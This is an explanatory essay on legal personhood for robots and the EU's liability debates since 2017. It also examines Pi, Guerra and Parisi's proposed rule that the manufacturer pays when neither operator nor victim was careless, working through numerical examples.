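# Daniel Pi and his co-authors on legal personhood for robots and liability for robot accidents

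## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

Legal personhood for robots would mean that the law treats a machine as having rights and duties in its own name, as it already does a company. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of accidents. A robot that learns from experience may injure someone in a way that its maker did not foresee and its user could not have stopped, and the victim still needs somebody to pay. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would owe the compensation themselves. Daniel Pi, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, and the economists Alice Guerra and Francesco Parisi addressed this problem in two papers that came out in 2021 and appeared in print in 2022. They propose that careless users and victims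 bear the loss, and that the manufacturer bear it otherwise. They doubt that liability could deter a robot.

### One accident under several rules

The Commission set up the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) describes an accident with an AI-driven robot that carries heavy parts around a factory. The robot's sensors malfunction, and it leaves its path, rolls out of the building and runs into a passer-by on the street. Suppose the injury costs €50,000. Unless some rule moves that loss to another party, the passer-by bears it.

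The most familiar ground for shifting the loss from the victim to someone else is negligence, the failure to take the care the law requires. The factory owner is the robot's operator, the party that uses it and keeps some control over it. If the owner skipped sensor checks that a reasonable firm would have run, the owner was negligent and owes the passer-by compensation. If the owner ran all the checks, the passer-by recovers nothing under a pure negligence rule. Courts also consider the victim's conduct, and someone who had climbed a barrier to film the robot might recover only part of the loss.

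Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took care. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) describes it as liability "despite the absence of fault", and mentions cars, hazardous activities and animals as the usual cases. The passer-by would have to prove only the injury and the robot's part in causing it. The expert group thought this was the right result for the factory robot.

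Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless, but the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A faulty sensor would probably count as a defect.

Suppose that the owner ran every check, the manufacturer built the robot well, and the passer-by was just walking along. Nobody was negligent, but someone must still bear the €50,000 loss. Economists call this remaining loss residual liability. A negligence rule leaves it with the victim, while strict liability puts it on the operator or the manufacturer, depending on which the legislature chooses.

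The choice between negligence and strict liability affects the activity level, meaning how much someone does a risky thing rather than how carefully. Suppose each carefully run trip through the factory yard carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a €50,000 injury, for an expected cost of 50 cents. If the trip is worth only 30 cents to the owner, it does more harm than good. Under a negligence rule the owner runs it anyway, because a careful owner doesn't have to pay for the injury. Under strict liability the owner would pay an average of 50 cents a trip, and so leaves the robot parked.

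In a last variation, nothing malfunctions. Over months of work, the robot has learned that the street is the quickest way to the loading bay, which nobody taught it or expected it to learn. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the problem posed by such learning machines a responsibility gap. People are ordinarily held responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine can no longer do this well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. But his argument concerned blame, and a legislature can require somebody to compensate victims without blaming anybody, as strict liability already does.

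Legal personhood would fill the gap differently. Maastricht University's *Should robots be given legal personhood?* defines it as the ability to hold rights and obligations, which a legislator can confer on anybody or anything. Companies have it, so a legal person need not be conscious or have the rights of a human being. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, distinguishes legal "subjects", such as people and corporations, from legal "objects". The factory robot is an object, so the passer-by has to sue someone behind it. If the robot were a subject, the passer-by could sue the robot itself.

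### What Parliament asked for

The proposal came from a report by Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg. A 2016 draft, which Fortune (2016) quoted, described electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". Patrick Schwarzkopf of VDMA, a German engineering association, told reporters that such a framework could happen in 50 years but not in 10. On 16 February 2017, members adopted the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) without the phrase about rights.

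Members explained in the preamble that existing liability rules cover cases where the harm can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. Once a robot can make autonomous decisions, they wrote, those rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible" for compensation. They also thought the 1985 directive would not be enough. They read it as covering only manufacturing defects, which the victim had to prove, and they expected robots that learn from experience to act in ways nobody could foresee.

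This is the legal version of the responsibility gap, and members overstated it. They conceded in the same preamble that the law could hold manufacturers, operators, owners or users strictly liable for what a robot does, whether or not they could have foreseen it. The preamble does establish that fault-based rules have a weakness and that defects are difficult to prove, but both problems can be remedied without creating a new kind of legal person.

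Most of paragraph 59 consists of such remedies. It is a list of six possible solutions that Parliament wanted the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" when assessing future legislation:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, with producers or owners taking out the policy, as happens with cars;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than pay for uninsured damage;
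- (c) limited liability, meaning a ceiling on what they could owe, for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee at the time of sale and periodic payments;
- (e) a registration number for each robot in an EU register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the fund's limits for property damage and the names of the contributors;
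- (f) a specific legal status for robots "in the long run".

Under option (f), "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Electronic personality might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. Members did not specify who would represent such a robot in court or where its money would come from, though the funds in the earlier options are the obvious source. But an injured passer-by could already claim against a registered robot's insurance policy and fund, so personhood would change only the defendant.

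In paragraph 56, Parliament stated that, at least at the present stage, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It also gave a rough formula for dividing that responsibility. Once the responsible parties are known, each should be liable in proportion to the instructions they gave the robot and to its autonomy, so the longer the training, the greater the trainer's share. Members wanted the Commission to decide between strict liability and what they called a risk management approach, which focuses on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects. They had in mind legal questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years.

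Parliament has published two different counts of the vote. Its press release from that day, *Roboty i sztuczna inteligencja* (2017, Polish version), gives 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, and the German broadcaster DW also reported 396 to 123. The summary in Parliament's Legislative Observatory, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The difference is too large to be a typing error. The majority was about two thirds of those taking part on the first count and three quarters on the second. But members were voting on the whole resolution, which also dealt with drones, care robots, surgical training and jobs, so neither count measures support for electronic persons. The Commission did not have to act on the request, but it had to give reasons if it declined.

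### The open letter of 2018

Opposition gathered a year later, while the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of CNRS, the French national research centre, feared that the strategy might include the idea. In a message published by SIDO Lyon (2018), she said she had written an open letter "to fight against this drift". Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. By 8 June 2018 there were 257, according to the RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post from Utrecht University whose author had also signed.

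In *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, Cuddy quotes the letter's blunt verdict that an electronic person would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The first argument was technical. Parliament had assumed that nobody could prove liability for a self-learning robot's acts, and the signatories attributed this to "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", encouraged by science fiction and sensational press announcements. This was a fair complaint in 2018, but it has aged more than the letter's other arguments because AI systems have since become far more capable and autonomous.

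The signatories' remaining arguments do not depend on what robots can do. They wrote that if the law modelled a robot's status on that of a natural person, the robot would acquire human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European human rights convention. If the law modelled it on a company's status, they argued, human beings would have to represent and direct the robot, and a robot has no such people behind it. They also rejected the Anglo-American trust as a model.

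The human rights argument is misdirected, because nobody in Parliament had proposed giving robots a right to dignity, and a company can owe damages without being a citizen. Delvaux herself replied that Parliament had never intended such rights and had simply asked the Commission for an analysis, as reported in Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. The company argument is stronger, though a legislature could meet it by requiring every electronic person to have a human representative. Delvaux seems to have imagined something close to that. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* gives her purpose as ensuring that "a robot is and will remain a machine with a human backing it".

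But if a human stands behind the robot, it is hard to see why the victim should not sue the human. Nevejans and Sharkey worried that manufacturers would use electronic persons to avoid liability for their own products. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the letter, shared the concern about incentives. She told Gizmodo that unpredictability was nothing new, since a cat makes autonomous decisions and nobody holds it legally responsible. At a Utrecht seminar prompted by the letter, Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the power to create legal persons at all. Parliament had relied on the treaty article for harmonising the single market, which is a narrow legal basis for an entirely new civil-law regime.

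### What the EU did instead

The expert group reported in November 2019 that giving autonomous systems a legal personality "is not necessary" for purposes of liability. It reasoned that civil liability is a duty to pay out of one's property, so a robot without assets could not compensate a victim. Someone would have to assign it funds, and those funds would cap what the victim could recover. The experts expected victims to try to reach the people behind the "electronic veil", as creditors of thinly funded companies do.

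The experts applied this reasoning to a driverless car that is itself liable for accidents. If the car's assets or insurance fall short, victims have good reason to pursue whoever benefits from the car. If the assets match what existing liability and insurance rules would pay, the car's legal personality is a formality. A single registered defendant would save the victim from having to work out whether the owner, the maker or a software supplier was at fault, and a defender of electronic persons could raise this in reply. Compulsory insurance and a register, both already on Parliament's list, would have the same benefit. The experts limited their conclusion to liability and took no position on company law, for instance on whether an AI could sit on a board.

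Instead of personhood, the experts recommended strict liability for robots and vehicles that move in public spaces and could typically cause significant harm. The operator would be liable. They defined an operator more broadly than Pi and his co-authors do, as anyone who both controls the risk and benefits from the activity, which can include a "backend" firm that keeps updating the software. If there are two operators, the one with more control over the risk is liable. The passer-by would collect compensation from the factory without proving fault, and the factory could then seek its money back from the robot's producer.

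Parliament adopted much the same view in its resolution of 20 October 2020. Members now wrote that harm from AI systems is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them, and that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". They still accepted that tracing a harmful act to a specific human decision may be impossible, which they had given in 2017 as a reason to consider electronic persons, but they now proposed to solve the problem by making everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable. They asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. Operators of other systems would be liable for fault and would have to prove that they took due care. Members also now opposed using a publicly funded EU compensation scheme to fill gaps in insurance.

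At least three US states, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Pope Leo XIV has warned that granting it may obscure human responsibility.

Parliament had asked for strict liability, but the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 dealt with proof instead. *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists new rights to information for claimants and presumptions of breach and causation that defendants could rebut. The member states would not accept even this. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to the EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* timeline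 and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

The EU did adopt the new Product Liability Directive, which it published in November 2024 to replace the directive of 1985. As adopted, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software as well as physical goods, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider, among other things, any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant can show that the defect or link is likely. This presumption does part of what the AI Liability Directive would have done, but only for claims against producers and others in the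 supply chain.

National law governs most of the rest, and it varies by country. The passer-by outside the factory can claim from the manufacturer if the robot was defective, and from the factory owner under the local fault or strict liability rule. If the robot was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect and the local rule requires fault, the passer-by still bears the €50,000 loss.

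## What Pi and his co-authors say about robots as legal persons

Daniel Pi studies accident law as an economist would, asking how each rule changes what people do. UNH Franklin Pierce, the University of New Hampshire's law school, hired him in 2023 after visiting posts at three other American law schools. He studied film in New York and law in Minnesota, and did his doctoral work in Hamburg and Bologna.

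### From the 2015 draft to the 2024 chapter

Pi's work on robots began almost two years before the European Parliament's resolution, with *Tort Law for Robots* (Guerra and Pi 2015), a draft dated April 2015 whose abstract does not mention personhood. Guerra and Pi took the standard economic model of an accident in which only the injurer can take precautions, and replaced the injurer with an automated machine. They wanted a rule that would encourage consumers to switch to safer machines and manufacturers to develop them, and they concluded that the best rule depends on how widely the technology has spread. While some people still do the job themselves, a tailored negligence standard gives them the right incentive to take care, but it does not improve on the standard model with respect to activity levels.

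Parisi joined Guerra and Pi for two companion papers, which appeared online in November 2021. *Liability for robots I* reviews the state of the law and contains the discussion of personhood. *Liability for robots II* presents a mathematical model of the rule they propose. *Robotic Torts* (2024), a handbook chapter they wrote with Levi Seidel, combines the earlier work into a single analysis and keeps the same rule.

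Pi seems to have published nothing on AI since then. On the ABA Law Student Podcast, in an episode from mid-2024 or later, he said he did not share the fear that generative AI will get dangerously out of hand. He suggested that regulators might tolerate self-driving cars that are slightly more dangerous than human drivers, as they tolerate 16-year-old drivers, because sales would pay for safer cars later. In his view, lawmakers should weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, and arguing about what is moral is like trying to "regulate what is the best flavor of ice cream". He did not bring up personhood, but someone who judges rules by their costs and benefits would care less about whether a robot deserves to be a legal person than about whether making it one would prevent accidents or pay for them.

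### Why liability does not deter a robot

In the first companion paper, Guerra and colleagues discuss personhood as a response to the responsibility gap. They note that a robot's operator often can't follow the robot's reasoning and would often be unwise to override it. They report that some legal scholars, including Eidenmüller and Carroll, would fill the gap by making the robot a legal person. Guerra and colleagues also write that the European Parliament "has proposed" such a status, though Parliament had only listed it for study.

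Pi and his co-authors surveyed existing law and found no robot that pays for its own accidents. US courts have held airlines liable for autopilot accidents since the 1960s. The reasoning today is that a human chose to engage the system and had a duty to override it if the flight became unsafe. Patients injured in robotic surgery typically sue the medical staff or the manufacturer. The survey's closest example of a robot with its own status is Vital, a program that a Hong Kong venture capital fund appointed to its board in 2014 as a member "with observer status". The co-authors seem to count this as a recognition of personhood, but letting a program vote on investments doesn't make it a legal person, which only the law can do.

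They also mention that the US road safety regulator has accepted that a self-driving system can be a car's "driver". This too is much less than personhood, because it does not allow the system to own property or be sued. Federal guidance from 2016 left the states to decide who pays after a crash.

The co-authors' main difficulty with robots as defendants is that liability would not deter them. Liability makes people careful because they want to avoid paying. Suppose a van driver can spend €200 on better tyres that would halve a 1% chance of causing a €50,000 injury. On average that prevents €250 of harm, so a driver who would have to pay for the injury buys the tyres. A robot has no such reason to take precautions, because its "personal freedoms and wealth are not at stake". The co-authors still consider a robot's lack of self-interest a good thing in itself.

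The second paper identifies the manufacturer as a party that liability can influence. Guerra and colleagues argue that negligence "cannot be meaningfully applied to robots" because a robot executes an algorithm rather than taking care. How often it causes accidents depends on how good the algorithm is, which depends on how much the manufacturer spent on research. If a court orders the robot to pay and the manufacturer loses nothing, the manufacturer has no reason to spend more.

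This is a good objection to a robot that stands alone, but not to legal persons in general. A company has no freedom to lose either. Liability works on companies because damages cost the shareholders money, and the shareholders can replace managers who let accidents happen. It could work on a robot in the same way, as long as somebody who can make the robot safer loses money when the robot pays. A programmer could also give the robot the goal of protecting its own bank balance, and it might then respond to the threat of damages. But the programmer would have to build in that goal, and could instead build in the goal of not running people over.

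The other difficulty is that courts often ask whether a defendant acted wilfully, could have foreseen the harm, or behaved honestly and in good faith. The co-authors think these concepts, which lawyers developed for humans, no longer fit. This matters less than the deterrence problem, because such questions rarely arise under strict liability, and Parliament's electronic person would apparently have been strictly liable. The difficulty would return if a legislature made robots liable only for negligence.

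### Giving the robot money

If the problem is that a robot has no wealth to lose, one solution is to give it some. Guerra and colleagues raise this idea at the end of the first paper as a subject for future research. They write that lawmakers could consider making robots that improve themselves beyond anything the manufacturer designed or foresaw into legal entities with assets attached to them, like corporations.

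In the simplest version, somebody posts a bond or puts money in escrow before the robot goes into service, and victims can collect from that fund. A small share of the robot's earnings could also go into the fund automatically. Claims too large for the fund would "possibly fall on the manufacturer or the robot's operator".

The share of earnings would add up slowly, so most of the money would have to be in the fund from the start. If a robot earns €50,000 a year and 2% goes into its fund, the fund grows by €1,000 a year and takes a century to reach €100,000. The authorities would also need to know which robots exist, which is feasible for a factory robot with a serial number but much harder for software. Pi made a similar point about regulation on the ABA Law Student Podcast, saying that he could run a generative AI bot on his home computer and the federal government would have no good way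 to check what he was doing with it.

The more ambitious version treats robots as profit-making businesses owned by investors, who would decide how much safety to pay for. The co-authors expect safer and more efficient robots to earn more and attract more capital, and unsafe ones to disappear from the market as badly run firms do. The idea is attractive partly because liability would no longer risk penalising manufacturers. The co-authors expect machine error to do far less harm than human negligence, and they worry that a badly chosen liability rule could stop the technology from developing.

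They add that such models could involve electronic personhood but do not have to. A bank can hold a bond without the robot owning anything. A legal entity with its own assets is more or less a legal person, but it can be an ordinary company that owns a single robot, so investors don't need a new kind of legal person.

### A €100,000 fund and a €1,000,000 loss

The co-authors do not say how large the robot's fund should be or settle who pays when it runs out. Both ideas depend heavily on the answers. Suppose a manufacturer puts €100,000 into a robot's fund, and the robot then causes a loss of €1,000,000. The fund pays €100,000, and the victim bears the other €900,000 unless the law makes a human or company behind the robot, such as the manufacturer or operator, liable for it.

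The same choice affects whether anyone builds a safer robot. Suppose the chance of this accident over the robot's working life is 1%, and a better sensor costing €3,000 would cut it to 0.5%. The sensor is worth fitting because it prevents an average of €5,000 in losses (0.5% of €1,000,000). But who saves that money depends on the rule.

| Who owes the €900,000 | Victim recovers | Average saving to the manufacturer | Average saving to the operator |
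|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €100,000 | €500 | €0 |
| The manufacturer | €1,000,000 | €5,000 | €0 |
| The operator | €1,000,000 | €500 | €4,500 |

When nobody owes the remainder, the manufacturer leaves the sensor out because it would be spending €3,000 to save €500. When the manufacturer owes it, the sensor saves more than it costs. When the operator owes it, the operator should be willing to pay €3,000 more for the safer robot, but only if the operator can tell which robot is safer, which may not be possible. In *Liability or No Liability?*, which extends the co-authors' rule to accidents without robots, Parisi (2023) argues that people usually learn how safe a new technology is only by using it.

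A larger fund would also help. In this example, the manufacturer has reason to fit the sensor if it stands to lose more than €600,000, and a fund of €1,000,000 would also compensate the victim in full. But every robot would need its own fund, though 99 in 100 would never have this accident. A thousand robots would tie up €1 billion to cover average losses of €10 million. Insurance could cover the same losses for about €10,000 per robot plus the insurer's costs, and an insurer that could verify the sensor might charge €5,000 less for a robot that had it.

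Investor-owned robots have the same problem. If investors can lose no more than the €100,000 in the fund, a robot without the sensor costs €3,000 less to build and only €500 more in expected claims. That makes it €2,500 more profitable, so competition favours the more dangerous robot, the opposite of what the co-authors expect. If the investors or their insurer must cover the whole €1,000,000, the robot without the sensor is €2,000 less profitable and competition favours the safer one. Shareholders in ordinary companies normally have limited liability, so a legislature that copied the corporate form would get the first result unless it also required enough capital or insurance.

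### Whether the co-authors are against personhood

Pi and his co-authors argue that liability cannot deter a robot the way it deters a human, and the rule they propose does not make the robot a defendant. But they don't say that legislatures should refuse to create electronic persons, and they call for research into whether a robot's rights and assets could be used to create incentives.

Their rule is also limited to robots over which a human operator has some control, even if that amounts to maintenance and responding to warnings. Guerra and colleagues exclude machines that are "completely capable of self-determination", for which a separate legal status has the most appeal. So the co-authors do without personhood for the robots they modelled and leave the question open for more autonomous ones. Pi does not seem to have taken a position on personhood outside this joint work.

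## Their own rule: the manufacturer pays when nobody was careless

Pi and his co-authors call their rule manufacturer residual liability. When neither the operator nor the victim was negligent, the manufacturer pays, and the victim doesn't have to show that the robot was defective. They think existing law lets manufacturers escape liability too often, and their oldest example comes from aviation.

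### Autopilots and slippery roads

The first autopilot, a gyroscopic wing leveller, dates from 1909. Guerra and colleagues recount that US courts applied strict liability in the early accident cases, but claimants did not bring these as product liability cases. Manufacturers rarely had to pay, and airlines paid instead, as in *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968). Manufacturers wrote enforceable disclaimers and safety warnings, fought claims hard and seldom settled, which won them a series of favourable precedents.

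Product liability law has changed a lot since then, but the airlines still pay. A claimant has to show that the risk was reasonably foreseeable, and an autopilot that meets the Federal Aviation Administration's requirements is unlikely to pose such a risk. So the airline bears the loss, even though it can train pilots and service aircraft but can't rewrite the autopilot's software.

The co-authors' other complaint is about design limitations, their term for a robot's harmful responses to circumstances that its makers did not foresee, where nothing malfunctioned. They give the example of a self-driving car that cannot know that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers use a certain street for drag racing. They argue that the manufacturer would not be liable under conventional product liability law, because leaving out one local fact is not a design flaw. Yet the manufacturer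 could have built cars that learn about such places and warn each other.

American law has made this kind of claim harder. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), "strict" product liability has moved towards a negligence test for design defects, and the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The victim on the slippery road may well win by pointing to rival cars that already share road data, but has a much weaker case if nobody has developed such a system. The co-authors therefore go a little too far when they say product liability doesn't reach design limitations, and the new EU Product Liability Directive may cover more of them. But they are right that a defect test gives manufacturers little reason to invent the safer design.

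### The four cases

Guerra and colleagues set out who bears the loss according to who was careful:

| Operator | Victim | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | Manufacturer |
| Careless | Careful | Operator |
| Careful | Careless | Victim |
| Careless | Careless | Operator (simple negligence), victim (contributory negligence) or both in proportion to fault (comparative negligence) |

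The three variants differ only when both people were careless. Suppose the factory owner ignored a warning from the robot, the passer-by had climbed a barrier, and the injury costs €50,000. Under simple negligence, the owner pays all of it. Under contributory negligence, the passer-by recovers nothing. Under comparative negligence, a court that put 70% of the fault on the owner would award €35,000. Pi and his co-authors show that the choice of variant does not affect anyone's incentives in their model, because when only one person is careless, that person bears the whole loss under every variant.

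An operator can be careless by, for example, using a medical robot on the wrong patient, sending a vessel out in weather too severe for it, altering the software or skipping maintenance. The rule covers only harm that results from a robot's decisions, such as when a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and cuts it out. It does not cover harm caused by a car's brakes failing, because it makes no difference then whether a human or a robot was driving.

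### How much research is enough

The co-authors look for the arrangement that costs society least. They write the total cost of accidents and of preventing them as

(wz/r)p(x, y)L + wx + zy + r

where:

- w is the operator's activity level, such as the number of trips the robot makes;
- z is the victim's activity level, such as how often someone walks past;
- x and y are what the operator and the victim spend on care per unit of activity;
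- p(x, y) is the basic probability of an accident, which falls when either of them takes more care;
- L is the loss if an accident happens;
- r is what the manufacturer invests in the robot, including safety research.

The expected accident loss is (wz/r)p(x, y)L. It rises with the activity levels w and z because an accident requires both a robot and somebody in its way. Dividing by r means doubling research halves the expected loss, a form the co-authors chose for convenience. Care costs money on every trip, so x is multiplied by w and y by z. Research spending isn't multiplied by activity, because safer software stays safer however often the robot runs.

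With care and activity held fixed, the best level of research is where the derivative of the cost with respect to r is zero. This gives −wzpL/r² + 1 = 0, so r = √(wzpL). At that level, one more euro of research prevents one euro of expected losses.

Suppose the robot makes 100 trips (w = 100), one person is exposed to it (z = 1), p is 0.04 and an accident costs €1,000,000 (L). Then wzpL is 4,000,000, and the best r is its square root, €2,000. The table leaves out the cost of care, which is the same in every row.

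| Research (r) | Expected loss | Total | Expected loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €4,000 | €5,000 | €40 |
| €2,000 | €2,000 | €4,000 | €20 |
| €4,000 | €1,000 | €5,000 | €10 |

A manufacturer that bears the residual loss pays r plus (wz/r)pL, which is the total in the table, so it chooses to spend €2,000. Under a pure negligence rule for operators and victims, it would pay only r and would want to spend as little as possible. Under a defect test, it would spend just enough that a court would not call the design defective. If that amount were €1,000, the manufacturer would save €1,000 and everyone else would lose €2,000.

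A court could in theory require a manufacturer to spend €2,000 on research and find it negligent if it spent less. Guerra and colleagues reply that courts don't know what further research would have cost or achieved, whereas manufacturers do.

Operators and victims still have a reason to be careful, because if they were careless, they would bear the loss. For example, if skipping checks saved an operator €5 a trip but doubled the chance of an accident, the operator would save €500 over 100 trips but owe €4,000 on average.

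The courts need some technical knowledge to make this work, because the right amount of human care falls as robots get safer. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, studied a similar rule, under which the user of an AI system is liable unless he double-checked its output, and the developer is liable if he did. They found that users would check too much in order to shift the liability to the developer. Once the system became accurate enough, users would stop checking and accept the liability, so the developer would have no reason to improve the system. The co-authors' rule avoids this only if courts stop requiring checks that are no longer worth making, so that a careful operator can skip them and the manufacturer remains liable.

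### Too many trips

As under a pure negligence rule, careful operators don't pay for accidents, so they use the robot too much. At the best level of research, each trip causes an expected loss of €20, but an operator would still make a trip worth only €15 after the cost of care. Careful victims also ignore the manufacturer's loss. If the passer-by went past twice as often, the expected loss would double to €4,000, but the passer-by would bear none of it.

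The co-authors' solution for operators is a usage fee of (z/r)pL, here €20 a trip. A self-driving car can record its mileage and a surgical robot its operations, so the manufacturer can charge by use. The operator then gives up the €15 trip. Over 100 trips the fees total €2,000, the manufacturer's whole expected liability.

A victim who is also a customer can be charged a fee, for instance through the fare in a self-driving taxi, but a pedestrian who has no dealings with the operator can't. In the conference abstract *Liability for Robots*, Parisi suggested that victims too would choose the right activity level, but the published paper concedes that strangers would not. Guerra and colleagues respond that every liability rule leaves somebody's choice uncontrolled, and that pedestrians' behavior probably matters less than that of manufacturers and operators. This is plausible for cars, since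 few people would walk less for fear of being hit by one.

They also argue that costs pass more easily from manufacturer to operator than the other way, because a manufacturer can measure how much an operator uses a robot, while an operator often can't tell which robot is safer. De Chiara and colleagues' model supports this. In it, making users liable leads the developer to invest the right amount in accuracy if users can observe that investment, but gives the developer no reason to invest anything if they can't. Airlines may be closer to being able to observe it, since they have engineers who can assess an autopilot, but a small firm with one delivery robot is not.

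Guerra and colleagues argue that manufacturers who can pass on the cost still have a reason to reduce it, because a safer robot would have a lower usage fee and so attract buyers. This works in the example. A buyer who pays for the research up front and then pays the fee on 100 trips spends €5,000, €4,000 or €5,000 in total, depending on the robot, and picks the cheapest, which has €2,000 of research. But the buyer must be able to compare full costs and must have several manufacturers to choose from. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which deals with companies that supply AI models to other firms, describes a case where making the supplier liable raises its access fees and leaves investment unchanged. In general, liability in that setting can raise or lower investment, because it makes safety more valuable but leaves less profit to pay for it.

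### Who proves that the operator was careless

Under an ordinary negligence rule, victims try hard to prove that the operator was careless, because otherwise they get nothing. Under the rule Guerra and colleagues propose, a careful victim gets paid whether or not the operator was careless. The manufacturer has the strongest reason to investigate, because it escapes liability if it can show that the operator was careless. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to install black boxes and dashboard cameras in cars and decision logs in surgical robots. They see this as an improvement because manufacturers can collect such evidence more easily than victims can.

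The drawback is that the manufacturer also writes the instructions. It could fill the manual with checks and have the robot issue constant alerts, so that after almost any accident the log would show that the operator had ignored one. Autopilot manufacturers used warnings to protect themselves in much the same way. A court would have to ask whether a reasonable operator would have followed the instruction, not just whether this operator did.

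Courts may also find carelessness where there was none. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. In the first round, 36% put some of the blame on the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how the researchers measured it, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim. The participants were online volunteers judging chatbots. If courts judging robots did the same, it would matter a great deal under a rule that frees the manufacturer whenever a human was negligent.

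In the numerical example, the main harm from such mistakes seems to be unfairness. Suppose courts wrongly blamed a careful operator or victim in half of all blameless accidents. The manufacturer would expect to bear only half the loss and would cut research spending from €2,000 to about €1,414. The total cost would rise by only 6%, to about €4,243, but half of the blameless accidents would leave a careful person with a €1,000,000 loss.

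### A mistake about prices

Guerra and colleagues also claim that their rule would make safer robots cheaper and drive dangerous ones off the market, but their argument contains a mistake. They write the manufacturer's total cost as r + (wz/r)pL and state that, under perfect competition, the price equals marginal cost, which they give as wzpL/r². That expression is actually the liability the manufacturer saves by spending one more euro on research. The marginal cost that sets a competitive price is the cost of supplying one more robot.

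In the example, their formula gives a price of €1 for a robot that costs its manufacturer €4,000 in research and liability. It gives €1 for every robot with the best level of research, however dangerous, because that level is the point where another euro of research saves one euro.

Part of the conclusion holds if the manufacturer has to spend r separately on each robot. Competition then pushes the price down to the lowest total cost, €4,000, and the cheapest robot has the right amount of safety, as Pi and his co-authors say. But safer robots are not always cheaper, since the robot with €4,000 of research is the safest of the three and costs €5,000.

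But manufacturers usually develop software once and copy it, which creates a bigger problem. Suppose 100 robots share the same research. The best r is now €20,000, and the expected liability is €200 a robot, which is also the cost of supplying one more robot if we ignore the hardware. At that price the manufacturer earns €20,000 in total, which covers its liability but none of its research. It has to charge about €400 a robot to break even, which it can do only if competitors can't copy the software and undercut it. Pi and his co-authors assume perfect competition, but a manufacturer that spends heavily on research needs some protection from competition.

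When a manufacturer has market power, liability alone may not lead it to do the right amount of research. In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, Langlais and Li (2024) modelled a monopolist whose robots can run autonomously or under human control. Under both strict liability and negligence, users took the right amount of care and the manufacturer did the right amount of maintenance. But the monopolist could spend too much or too little on research under any combination of the two rules. In the later version, *Which Liability Laws for Robots?* (2025), the best combination depends on the size of the market, and strict liability for everyone is never best.

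De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, reached nearly the opposite result for roads shared by human drivers and fully autonomous cars. They found that strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers is better than negligence and leads to more efficient research. Neither model refutes the co-authors' rule, because neither contains that exact rule, but the different results show how much the choice of liability rule depends on assumptions about the market.

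Guerra and colleagues call their result "second-best". They acknowledge that nobody has tried the rule, so they can offer only theoretical conjectures about how it would work.

### Old robots and bankrupt manufacturers

The model also assumes that the manufacturer can pay. A manufacturer with only €250,000 in assets creates the same problem as a robot with too small a fund. It chooses r as if the loss were €250,000, so it sets r at €1,000 instead of €2,000. Compulsory insurance would help here too.

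A careless operator may be unable to pay too. Guerra and colleagues say their rule is efficient regardless of the operator's assets, but that is true only if the operator is careful. An operator with no assets has little financial reason to be careful, and the rule doesn't make the manufacturer pay in the operator's place.

The co-authors discuss what happens as robots get old. A manufacturer that remains liable for an outdated robot has a reason to offer free upgrades or maintenance plans, set an expiry date, or lease robots instead of selling them. The heaviest users would also want to upgrade first. If a safer model cuts the cost of care by €2 per trip, it saves €2,000 for someone who makes 1,000 trips and €100 for someone who makes 50.

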